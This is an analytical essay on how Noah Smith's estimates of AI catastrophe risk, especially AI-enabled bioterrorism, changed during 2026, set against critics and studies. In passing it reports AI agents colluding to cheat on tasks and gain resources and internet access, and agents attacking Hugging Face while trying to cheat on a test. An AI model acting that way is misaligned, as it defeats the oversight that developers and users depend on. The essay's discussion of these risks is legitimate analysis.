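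The developers with AI scored 50 percent on average and those without it scored 67 percent. The 17 percent in Smith's quotation is the difference in percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The AI group did worst, relative to the others, on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people would need most if farm software failed. They had finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it do the work.

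The trial is good evidence that relying on AI can stop people from learning a new tool, but much weaker evidence for the future Smith describes. The sample was small, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and the trial did not test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The assistant also answered questions in a chat window, and someone who hands a whole project to an agent might learn even less.

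One reader used arithmetic to argue that Smith should not worry. Calculators and spreadsheets eliminated the job of adding up columns of figures, but schools still teach children to add. The reader wrote that people are probably worse at addition than they used to be but could quickly relearn it. Programming is harder to relearn, particularly when the task is to understand millions of lines that no person wrote, but society needs only a few people who can do it. In April 2020, when unemployment claims overloaded New Jersey's old computer systems, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The appeal shows that a shortage can go unnoticed until an emergency, but the governor could ask for volunteers because some people still had the skill.

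### Whether a rival AI could repair the damage

Smith ranks starvation below bioterrorism because he expects AI to remain divided among many companies. If the AI that writes tractor software went rogue, people could ask a different AI to fix it. He admits this would fail if all the AIs colluded, or if the rogue one locked people out and they couldn't bring in another.

Several readers found the general idea comforting. One compared it to the constant low-level war between hackers and defenders, in which each side improves in response to the other. This kind of defense works well for software because engineers can copy an AI's repair to a million machines at almost no cost, whereas in a pandemic someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

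But having many suppliers helps only if they don't all fail at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers can turn to three AIs, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of being unusable in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 200 chance of an event that disables all of them, such as an attack on a cloud company whose computers they share, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 200, so the risk of a shared failure matters far more than the number of suppliers.

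A capable rival also needs access. To repair a tractor, it might need the original code, the digital keys that let the manufacturer install updates, and a working connection to the machine. An attacker who had changed the keys could force technicians to visit each machine in person while the crop rotted in the field. Smith mentions being locked out as a possibility, but a competent attacker would try that first.

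Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of OpenAI's agents that colluded in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. They write that the agents debated, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group. The episode shows that having many separate agents provides little protection when they come from the same developer, but it does not show that models from competing companies would collude.

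People would also have to decide which AI to trust with the repair, which would require them to understand something about the software themselves. Smith's reassurance therefore depends partly on the skills he expects people to lose. Forster anticipated a similar difficulty, since the Mending Apparatus that repairs his Machine also breaks down.

Smith's assumption is therefore reasonable if one company's software fails, but much weaker if someone deliberately attacks the whole system. Farmers could greatly improve their chances by keeping some machines that run without a network connection, and manufacturers could store old versions of their software where updates can't reach them.

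### From 1 percent to 10 percent

Shapira released a follow-up interview with Smith on his podcast, *Doom Debates!*, on 17 March 2026. He had released their first debate on *Doom Debates* on 5 January, but refers to it as the December 2025 episode, presumably because they recorded it then. Smith's estimates in the two conversations, including what he recalled in March about his earlier views, were roughly these:

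| Outcome | First debate | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence causes extinction | 0.1% | About the same |
| A superintelligence causes the collapse of civilization | Perhaps 1% | About the same |
| People use obedient AI agents to cause collapse or extinction | No separate estimate | About 10% |

Shapira announced a tenfold rise in the episode's title, and Smith agreed with the figure, which is correct for the collapse of civilization. The new 10 percent shouldn't be called a hundredfold increase over the old 0.1 percent, because the old number covered only extinction. Shapira suggested that the chance of a collapse from which humanity never recovers might be 5 percent, but Smith said he didn't know enough to give a useful number.

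Smith had reached 10 percent partly by questioning the best AI models. They started at 1.5 percent, and he raised one consideration after another until he had "badgered them up to ten percent". He then looked at a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10 percent. He decided that people should act as if the 10 percent group was right.

This is a weak basis for a number. Chatbots tend to give way to a persistent user, and Smith pushed them only toward higher estimates. Someone who kept offering them reasons for calm might have kept them near 1 percent. The experts' figure also does not directly support a 10 percent chance of a man-made plague, because they were asked about AI in general, including a takeover by a superintelligence, which Smith considers very unlikely. And someone who thinks the risk is below 10 percent can still sensibly act as if it were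 10 percent, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, published in August, Smith again put the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism would bring down civilization at about 10 percent, "off the top of my head".

Shapira asked what figure Smith would have given for the same danger a year earlier. Smith said about 10 percent, which seemed to mean that nothing had changed. He then explained that he would have said 10 percent if someone had told him what AI agents would be like.

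Smith was describing a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. Suppose he had always put the risk at 12 percent if powerful, obedient agents arrived and at 1 percent if they didn't. When he thought such agents were only 10 percent likely to arrive, his overall estimate should have been 2.1 percent. Once he thought their arrival was 80 percent likely, it should have risen to 9.8 percent, even though he had learned nothing new about viruses.

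But he also said that he had not been thinking about AI bioterrorism in the first debate, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had directed his attention to superintelligence. The chapter list for that debate broadly supports him. It has sections on the breakout of a single AI, on contented "stoner" AI and on jobs, but none on biological weapons, though one ten-minute section covers the mechanisms of doom. In his February post, however, he wrote that his greatest worry was "still" AI bioterrorism, so he seems to have known about the danger for some time without including it in his estimate.

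Smith told Shapira that only a virus or an army of killer robots could kill off humanity, and that the virus was by far the greater threat. He did not take up the starvation scenario from his own post when Shapira mentioned it. He also said that all the world's nuclear weapons would probably kill no more than 150 million people and would not cause a nuclear winter. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but Smith gave Shapira no reason for ruling out a nuclear winter.

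### Chatbot, genie, god

Smith now expects AI to develop in three stages, which he calls chatbot, genie and god. A chatbot talks. A genie can do a lot and can work for a long time without supervision, but it pursues whatever goal its user gives it. A god has stable goals of its own. Smith thinks a genie is more dangerous than a god because he sees little reason for a god to kill people, whereas he knows that some humans want to.

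Smith said the economist Chad Jones had come to a similar view. Jones had once expected the best and worst effects of advanced AI to arrive together, but now thought the worst might come first.

In this account, agents showed Smith that AI was becoming capable and also changed his view of whether it would stay obedient. He had assumed that an AI that could work alone for a long time would start to go its own way. Then he watched people tell Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a website or set up a shell company, and saw that it "just does it" and rarely wavers. He concluded that AI could remain what he called a dutiful slave even as its power and autonomy grew enormously.

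This led him, unusually, to lower his estimate of the risk when an agent disobeys. One reason is that an AI that doesn't always follow orders might refuse a murderous one. He compared such an AI to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The other reason is that small acts of disobedience alert AI companies and the public before a large one occurs.

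Incidents later in 2026 support the second reason better than the first. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack as a reason to slow AI development, as Smith reported in September. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and an AI that breaks rules to get a better result may have no objection to harming people. Petrov disobeyed because he doubted that the reported attack was real, and Smith's first reason applies only to AI that disobeys on similarly good grounds.

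The path to catastrophe that Smith considers second most likely also involves a kind of disobedience. An agent might misunderstand an instruction and create a deadly virus that nobody asked for. This is closer to the classic worry about AI with unintended goals than Smith's criticism of Yudkowsky suggests.

Smith acknowledged that agents were still sloppier than the headline measurements of their progress suggest, but he didn't find that reassuring. He said it takes much more reliability to drive a car down the street than to kill the world. A driver has to succeed on nearly every trip, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. The attacker loses this advantage if failed attempts lead to arrests or better defenses, and Smith expects small disasters to have that effect.

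Some readers were more afraid of what rulers would do with a genie. One wrote that once machines can do all physical and mental work, people will turn from a source of profit into a cost, and an authoritarian elite might decide to have fewer of them. The perfectly obedient AI that Smith pictures would make this worse, since a dictator usually needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Another reader worried more about incompetence than malice, and feared that AI would take over management, try to please everyone and cover up its mistakes while everything slowly stopped working. A third replied that companies run this badly would lose to competitors that used AI more sensibly. This is a good answer for companies, but it doesn't cover governments, which have no competitors waiting to replace them.

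### Whether Yudkowsky deserves credit

Toward the end of the interview, Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved "Bayesian points", since he and others had said in 2023 that LLMs looked like progress toward agents. In Bayesian reasoning, people should put more trust in the view under which the observed outcome was more likely. Suppose capable LLM agents by 2026 were 60 percent likely under Yudkowsky's view and 10 percent likely under Smith's 2023 view. Their arrival should then multiply the odds of Yudkowsky's view over Smith's by six.

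Smith refused to give Yudkowsky any credit and said he now thought less of him. He argued that Yudkowsky and his allies had talked only about superintelligence, which made it harder to warn policymakers about anything else and so made a catastrophe more likely. He said that people in Washington first asked him, "You're not with the Yudkowsky people, are you?"

That answers a different question, because a person can forecast correctly and still campaign badly. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for foreseeing that an AI could do harm by emailing laboratories and paying people, since Smith's own nightmare is now an agent that sets up a shell company and orders viruses. Shapira conceded that he wasn't sure how definite Yudkowsky had been about agents. The readers who told Smith in March 2023 about LLMs that used tools and controlled drones were more specific, and they were right. None of this confirms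 Yudkowsky's central claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Current agents' obedience doesn't refute it either, because a deceptive system would also obey at first.

Smith complained about campaigning because he believes governments never take drastic action against something that has never happened. He said the United States did not watch fertilizer sales closely until Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and that officials had heard for years that someone might fly planes into buildings. He advised Shapira to start by frightening people about bioterrorism using existing agents, arguing that anyone who can't be scared of that will never be scared of a machine god.

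"Never" is too strong, because in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health restricted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, though no such experiment had caused an outbreak. But the scientists doing the work had asked for caution, and the rules applied to a small field that depended on government money. Shapira replied that some people in Washington support Yudkowsky's message, and Yudkowsky and colleagues note that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress in January 2026. This kind of attention does not yet meet Smith's test, which was policy.

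The two men disagreed less about what to do. Smith said the difference between Shapira's estimate of 50 percent and his own of 10 percent did not affect the direction policy should take, because 10 percent was high enough to justify drastic action. He didn't know whether that action should include a pause in AI development. He said that a couple of years earlier he would have thought people were about as scared as they should be, but now he thought they were not scared enough.

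## February to December 2026: why engineered pandemics became his main fear

In 2023 Smith thought an LLM could do little more for a terrorist than speed up a literature search. By February 2026 he had put AI bioterrorism at the top of his list of dangers, and he wrote that it was keeping him up at night. He returned to it on 28 August in *Here's how we're all going to die* and on 4 December in his conversation with Naam. Each time, he feared that a malicious person would use AI to obtain dangerous pathogens and release them, and that the disease would spread before anyone could stop it.

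The attacker in Smith's scenario became more ordinary during the year. In February he was a terrorist in a near future when machines do almost all virology. In August he was an unhappy sixteen-year-old in 2029 with a good AI model, but not the world's best. Smith wrote that he had been describing the scenario to people for months and had not heard "an even halfway-convincing argument" that it was far-fetched.

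In the August post he gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10 percent chance of bringing down civilization and about a 30 percent chance of causing "truly world-changing levels of destruction". The 30 percent presumably includes the 10 percent, which leaves about 20 percent for a disaster that civilization survives. He did not give a time period. A 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year if spread over ten years, but about 0.1 percent a year over a century, which would also give governments much longer to prepare.

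Smith had told Shapira in March that he would lower his estimate if someone showed him that such a virus will always be extremely hard to engineer, or that it is extremely hard to make an AI agent ignore its refusals. Within two weeks of the August post, the biologist Claus Wilke argued that such a virus is that hard to engineer.

### From automated laboratories to a pandemic

Smith's argument begins with the economics of biological laboratories, where AI and robots are taking over more of the work and keeping people involved may be slower and more expensive. In February Smith asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about the danger, and its answers were more cautious than his own view. According to them, a catastrophic outbreak from one compromised laboratory was unlikely but not negligible, AI could not yet replace experiments, and people should stay involved in biological research. The model soon stopped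 answering because the subject triggered its safeguards, which Smith found encouraging. But he doubted that laboratories everywhere, including in China, would keep people involved when full automation would make them more competitive.

He was generalizing from coding agents, and virology fits the pattern badly. Cells take days to grow however good the software is, and biologists often need an experiment to find out whether a design works. Safety checks can also be cheap compared with the work. In an invented example, if a laboratory charged $2,000 for a job and paid someone $20 to check who ordered it and why, dropping the check would save only 1 percent of the price. A government could require such checks without making its laboratories uncompetitive, although any country that did not require them would remain a weak point.

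Smith then argues that one person with murderous intentions is enough. But "most people don't want to do terrorism," the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise. Even expertise may not be enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

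AI could make murderous people more dangerous by giving them skills they lack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in ten million wants to cause a pandemic, which is 800 people worldwide. If one in 100,000 of them has the necessary skill, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.008, so there is probably none. If AI allows one in ten of the 800 to succeed, there are 80 capable attackers.

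In the December post, Smith and Naam take the year's cyberattacks as a sign that plenty of people would ask AI for a deadly pathogen. This is weak evidence, because most people who break into computers want money, and a pandemic can kill the person who starts it. More relevant evidence comes from *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), which reports that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users hiding their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The users' intentions are unclear, and some may have hidden their country only because Anthropic does not offer Claude there.

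Smith also argues that an obedient model gives no protection. The teenager's model is "well-aligned" in Smith's sense, so it does exactly what the teenager tells it. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, and this probably stops many people. But if 19 of 20 capable models refuse reliably, a determined attacker will look for the twentieth. Protection depends on the least careful developer, unless something outside the model also hinders the attacker.

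### Five reassurances that Smith rejects

In August Smith listed the reasons people most often gave him for staying calm:

- AI will produce vaccines in time.
- Nature does not produce viruses this deadly.
- It is extremely difficult to design one.
- Terrorists lack laboratory experience.
- Nobody has done it so far, so it must be harder than Smith thinks.

Smith argued against relying on vaccines because the virus has a head start. Work on a vaccine begins when people start to die, and design is only the first stage. Distributing the Covid vaccines took months even after companies knew how to make them. Moderna's experience supports his argument. The company settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December, so faster design could have saved only a few days. AI might also shorten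 trials and manufacturing, but people would still have to deliver and inject billions of doses.

Delay is dangerous because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, they grow 64-fold in 30 days and about 4,000-fold in 60. That calculation assumes nobody changes their behavior, but in 2020 people began staying at home long before there was a vaccine. Smith avoids this problem by supposing that most people catch the disease before anyone knows it exists. Without that assumption, his case against relying on vaccines is still good, but the fall of civilization becomes much less likely.

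Some people object that nature doesn't produce such viruses. Smith and Naam answer that natural pathogens kill as a side effect of reproducing, whereas a person could set out to make one that kills. This is a good reason not to treat the worst natural disease as a limit, but someone designing a virus would still face physical constraints.

Smith is most dismissive of the argument that nobody has yet caused an engineered pandemic. He calls it "a very foolish attitude toward risk management" to disbelieve in the danger until it kills us. Still, decades without such an attack are some evidence that it was very hard for people working without AI. They are little evidence of how hard it is for people with capable AI agents, which had existed for only a year or so.

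### What the virology test measured

The claim that terrorists lack laboratory experience is easier to test. In February Smith quoted a TIME report on a 2025 exam in practical virology. Researchers from four organizations, including the Center for AI Safety and the nonprofit SecureBio, worked with virologists to write very hard questions about why laboratory procedures go wrong. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent.

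The experts' score looks strangely low because of how the exam is marked. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, each with a list of statements, and a person gets credit for a question only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. If each question had six statements and people judged each one independently, someone who was right about 78 percent of the statements would score about 22 percent, and someone who was right about 87 percent would score about 44 percent. o3 did outperform the virologists, but "twice as good" exaggerates the difference.

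The result came years earlier than forecasters had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, when AI would match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2034. According to the institute's summary, which Smith and Naam reproduce, AI had matched such a team by April 2025.

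The institute also asked experts how this would change the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent once AI reached that level. A yearly risk of 1.5 percent adds up to about 14 percent over ten years. If Smith's 10 percent also refers to ten years, about seven in ten of those epidemics would have to end civilization for the two estimates to agree. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be much smaller than Covid, so Smith is far more pessimistic than these experts, even though they thought AI could make an epidemic five times as likely.

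The exam also leaves out most of what a beginner would find hard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing biology tests assess factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen, but not manual skill or whether a beginner can get expert advice from a model and use it over weeks of work. A virologist who asks o3 about a failed experiment already knows which details matter and can often tell when the answer is wrong.

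### A trial with beginners in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues measured these practical skills in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the main stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone and received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to proceed and which materials to request.

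The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use the same resources plus the best LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, and participants had four hours of training in using them.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
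| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Chance could easily explain the difference on the core tasks. It could also explain the difference on the cell-growing task, though less easily. But the people with LLMs finished growing cells about six days sooner, and they generally got further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher success rate on 21 of them.

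Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that LLMs make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs may therefore have helped modestly or not at all. The range is far below a hundredfold increase in the number of people able to do such work, which would transform the risk.

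The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some procedures. But on the task that required the most specialized analysis, they often gave wrong answers, and the people using them were no more likely than the other group to ask for the right materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

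This trial is the best evidence against treating exam scores as a measure of danger, but it used models from mid-2025 that advised people through a chat window. By December 2026 developers had released much stronger ones. The trial also tested whether AI can teach a beginner to do laboratory work, whereas the teenager in Smith's scenario does none because AI arranges everything for him. To test that scenario, researchers would need to find out how far an AI agent can get in the real world and where suppliers or officials would stop it.

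### The biologists' case against Smith

*AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, a post on Doug Belshaw's website, quotes long passages from Wilke's reply to Smith. Wilke develops AI systems for designing proteins and, "unlike Noah Smith", he notes, has designed viruses on a computer. He accepts that somebody may eventually do harm with an AI-designed biological agent, but he expects the harm to be on the scale of a bomb in a busy shopping mall, with perhaps a couple of thousand deaths at most. He is "quite confident" that for at least another few decades nobody needs to worry about an attack that kills millions.

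Wilke's main reason is that biology involves trade-offs. The features that help a virus spread often conflict with those that make it lethal, and he sees no reason to think AI could get around this. Scientists have not done the basic research that would show how, and he thinks AI cannot work it out without long, expensive experiments. He compares the belief that it could to a religion.

Wilke also argues that the most lethal disease doesn't cause the most deaths, because people take great care to avoid an illness that kills most of its victims. Covid killed many millions, but it was mild enough that other people dismissed it, so it kept spreading. He considers it close to the worst possible pandemic virus and doubts that a designed one could do more damage.

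Smallpox is a counterexample to that last claim. It killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, a far higher share than Covid did, and still spread widely for centuries. Smith reminded Shapira of what it did to Native Americans, who had no immunity. He also mentioned the Black Death, which supports both sides. It killed at least a third of Europe's people, so pandemics can be far worse than Covid, but European civilization survived.

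Wilke's point about experiments is stronger, and other specialists agree with much of it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes every stage of making a new transmissible agent with AI as challenging, from design to building and testing. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds that three technical barriers currently make it very unlikely that one person or a very small group could engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. It also proposes ways to tell whether future AI systems are weakening those barriers, so its conclusion about the present is compatible with Smith's worry about 2029.

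In August 2026, Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reported that researchers had used AI to design working viruses that were new to science. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and are more than 90 percent similar to existing ones. Designing a virus that could cause a pandemic would be harder, and the scientists still had to make and test the AI's designs in a laboratory.

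Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in bioengineering, disagrees with both fear like Smith's and calm like Wilke's. He writes that AI cannot invent a wholly new virus and that nobody can make one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. But AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, which makes it easier for moderately skilled people to alter existing viruses. His example is protein design, where a team in 2022 had to test about 1,000 designs to expect one success, but by 2025 had to test only about two. Wilke is right that AI does not eliminate experiments, but it can greatly reduce how many a team needs.

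Sam Rodriques, a founder of the AI research organization FutureHouse, thinks people are "totally miscalibrated" about the risk. In the post that Smith and Naam reproduce, he says people should not discuss AI-engineered weapons as if they were literally the end of the world, and that the benefits to medicine will be much larger. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Nobody can check this for the collapse of civilization, so neither Rodriques nor Smith can show whether Smith's number is right.

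Whether the medical benefits outweigh the danger depends mostly on how likely the danger is. If a collapse would kill nearly all of the world's eight billion people, a 1 percent chance of one amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so an AI that cured every cancer would take eight years to save that many lives. At Smith's 10 percent, it would take 80 years. Even then, people would not have to give up the medicine, because governments can try to reduce the danger and keep the benefits.

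### Esvelt's answer and its limits

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who has spent years developing defenses against pandemics, replied to Rodriques in September that he wished the skeptics were right. In the passages Smith and Naam quote, he asks colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization". He argues that a biologist who can't see how someone might do it hasn't shown that nobody can, particularly since a careful person who did see a way would keep quiet. He cites as a precedent the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 after reading Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of practical atomic energy, and then tried to keep dangerous knowledge secret.

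Esvelt is right that the published literature probably understates what specialists know. But secrecy can explain the lack of evidence for almost anything, so it gives no reason to believe that such a weapon is possible. The Szilard example is also selective, because people remember Rutherford's mistake and forget the experts who correctly dismissed bad ideas.

Esvelt also concedes that any single design might fail, as most projects in biology do, but he worries about what happens with "enough potential shots on goal". If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5 percent. This would make Smith's estimate look reasonable even though each attacker would almost certainly fail.

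The calculation works only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. If Wilke is right about the biology, they will all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that he is right for the next few decades, and the odds above apply only if he is wrong. The overall chance from 1,000 attempts then falls to 1.9 percent, and no number of attempts could raise it above 20 percent. Smith's 10 percent therefore depends heavily on how confident he is that Wilke is wrong.

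Esvelt (2026), in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, also opposes relying on better vaccines. He argues that defenses that usually work against blind evolution "will fail miserably against a competent attacker" who can study them and design around them. He points to the Soviet Union, which secretly employed tens of thousands of researchers on biological weapons for decades and accepted that using these weapons in war would probably harm its own people. The program is evidence that fear of harming one's own side doesn't always deter attackers. But the program needed those researchers, and AI would have to replace nearly all of them before a teenager could be the competent attacker Esvelt describes.

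### Mathematics as a warning to biologists

In December Smith answered the skeptical biologists with an example from mathematics. In October 2026 Terence Tao, whom many consider the greatest living mathematician, predicted that AI would probably take until 2050 to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. AI proved it a few weeks later. Smith and Naam present this as one of many cases in which AI has astonished the experts in a field, and conclude that biologists' doubts offer little reassurance.

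Tao knew the problem as well as anyone and was still wrong by more than two decades. The virology forecasts were wrong in the same direction. These errors are a good reason to distrust an expert's predicted date when the main uncertainty is how fast AI will improve.

But mathematics is the field in which AI's progress should transfer least to biology. An AI can try a million lines of argument inside a data center, and a computer can check every step of the result. The community behind Lean, a programming language for such checks, certified the Riemann proof a day after its release. A biological design has to go through experiments with living material, which take time and money. Laboratory results may also fail to predict what happens in a human population. Much of Wilke's argument is about these experiments, so a cleverer AI would weaken it only by needing fewer of them or making them faster.

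Smith admits that biology is not mathematics, and adds that if it were, doomsday pathogens would already have killed us. This weakens the analogy, because he is accepting that something other than a lack of intelligence has been holding such attacks back.

Experts have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Ten years later hospitals still employed them, partly because the job involves more than reading scans. Smith's examples are all cases where AI progressed faster than experts expected, so they can't be used to estimate how often it progresses more slowly.

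He has better evidence from biology itself. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using specialized biology models, and that laboratory tests had confirmed the designs. One specialist whom Smith and Naam quote had expected specialized models to stay ahead longer. The result also weakens Kaelber's October argument that slowing the most advanced models probably would not prevent biological threats, since biologists rely on other tools for design. If general models can do the same work, controls on them will matter more. Still, designing a protein is a much smaller task than designing a virus that spreads among people.

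Smith's most useful argument in December, which does not depend on the analogy, is that people should consider what AI will be able to do by the time society has a strong defense, not what it can do today. If the defense takes 15 years to build and the danger arrives in 10, society will go five years without adequate protection, even if the skeptics are right about today's AI. If Wilke's "few decades" means 30 years, the same defense will be ready in time, but only if governments start within the next 15.

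### Protecting people who cannot be patched

In the December post, Smith and Naam contrast biological defense with cybersecurity. Engineers understand software and can rewrite it, so AI might eventually make a program almost impossible to break into, but nobody understands the human body that well or can rebuild it that freely. "Our bodies will never be fortresses," Smith writes, so part of the defense has to take place outside them. The measures they outline are better vaccines and treatments, better pathogen detection, early-warning systems, and sterilizing indoor air. They also want to stop anyone from creating biological weapons.

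Cleaner air is a particularly good defense against Esvelt's attacker. Someone designing a germ might find a way around one vaccine, but filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light work against a very wide range of airborne germs, including unidentified ones. If ventilation replaces the air in a well-mixed room twice an hour, adding filters that do the equivalent of eight more replacements removes virus five times as fast and cuts its concentration to a fifth.

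Suppose that each infected person infects three others, two through shared room air and one through close contact. Filters in every room would cut the airborne infections from two to 0.4, so each person would infect 1.4 others. The epidemic would still grow, but much more slowly. If testing and isolation then prevented 30 percent of the remaining infections, the figure would fall to 0.98 and the epidemic would shrink. Neither measure would be enough alone. The benefit would be smaller at first because not all buildings would have filters.

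Early warning leaves more time for every other response. One method is to sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for sequences that are quickly becoming more common, which could reveal a new pathogen before doctors recognize a new disease. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner has one sixty-fourth as many cases.

Prevention is harder because it relies on many companies and countries. Biosecurity specialists often recommend requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that this rule, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, would reduce the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent, close to its level without the advance in AI. If they are right, the risk depends almost as much on policy as on technology, and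 government action should lower Smith's 10 percent considerably.

Smith's critics want many of the same defenses. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Wilke calling for surveillance, vaccination, research into faster vaccines and new antiviral drugs, and cleaner indoor air. Kaelber considers the cornerstone to be the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layers of defense in place before anyone proves that AI-enabled weapons work.

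Natural pandemics alone would justify much of this spending, so governments can start on air filters and early warning without first deciding who is right about AI. The size of the risk matters more for measures that burden everyone else, such as restricting biological research or withholding capable models from the public. Someone who agrees with Wilke would expect those measures to bring very little benefit.

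### Why experts do not put biology first

Smith complained in August that few people were working on the problem. Most commentators were discussing jobs, and he thought prominent people in AI safety were trying to prevent superintelligence instead of studying the specific ways it might kill us. He also cited two 2026 surveys of experts in which biological risk "doesn't stand out" from other dangers of AI, such as cyberattacks and political manipulation.

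How much this counts against him depends on what the experts were rating. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of killing 1,000 people and an engineered pandemic has a 1 percent chance of killing a billion. The cyberattack is 50 times as likely, but its expected toll is 500 deaths, compared with 10 million for the pandemic. Experts would rank the cyberattack first by likelihood but the pandemic first by expected deaths. Smith ranks mainly by severity, and calls cyberattacks "a pinprick" next to a pandemic that ends civilization.

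Smith is inconsistent about how far to trust experts. He used a survey of them to support his 10 percent estimate in March, set aside their views on biological risk in August, and in December cited their virology forecasts as evidence that they underestimate AI. He could reply that the forecasts reveal a specific error, that experts expect AI to improve too slowly. But correcting that error would raise the estimate for every danger that capable AI might cause, including cyberattacks and the superintelligence he considers unlikely to hurt us. To rank biological risk first, he needs a reason specific to biology. The best one he offers is that engineers can repair computers after an attack, but nobody can revive people killed by a pandemic.

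## July to November 2026: superintelligence, slowing down and China

In July 2026, Smith wrote that superintelligence had already arrived and that the world remained much the same. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. But people still drove to work, sat at their computers and collected their pay. AI had not caused mass unemployment, productivity was growing decently but not amazingly, and America had slightly more long-distance truckers than ten years earlier. A month later, Smith warned that a teenager might bring down civilization with a virus.

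### Why so little had changed

Smith thought that intelligence might have diminishing returns. He discussed François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI's abilities, and his comparison of improving a mind to making a ball rounder, where more polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Smith added that even a perfect reasoner needs data, and that in a chaotic system a tiny measurement error soon ruins any forecast. Machines might therefore never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

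He still expected AI to make the economy much more productive, because computers have advantages that don't depend on being smarter than people. Companies can get more AI by building data centers, whereas the number of human workers depends on the birth rate. AI might also collect know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. Each employee knows different tricks and no one knows them all, so rivals can't steal the method. Smith thought AI could piece such knowledge together using cameras and sensors. It might also learn to exploit patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to understand, as LLMs have done with language.

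Smith could believe all this and still fear a catastrophe, because an economy changes only when millions of companies reorganize their work, while a pandemic needs one successful attacker. But the argument in his July post also bears on how likely an attacker is to succeed. If slow experiments and messy systems limit even a brilliant AI, the biologists who told Smith to calm down are probably right. If AI can absorb unwritten skills, as Smith's hopes for industry require, it could also supply the laboratory know-how that most would-be attackers lack, removing a barrier that protects us.

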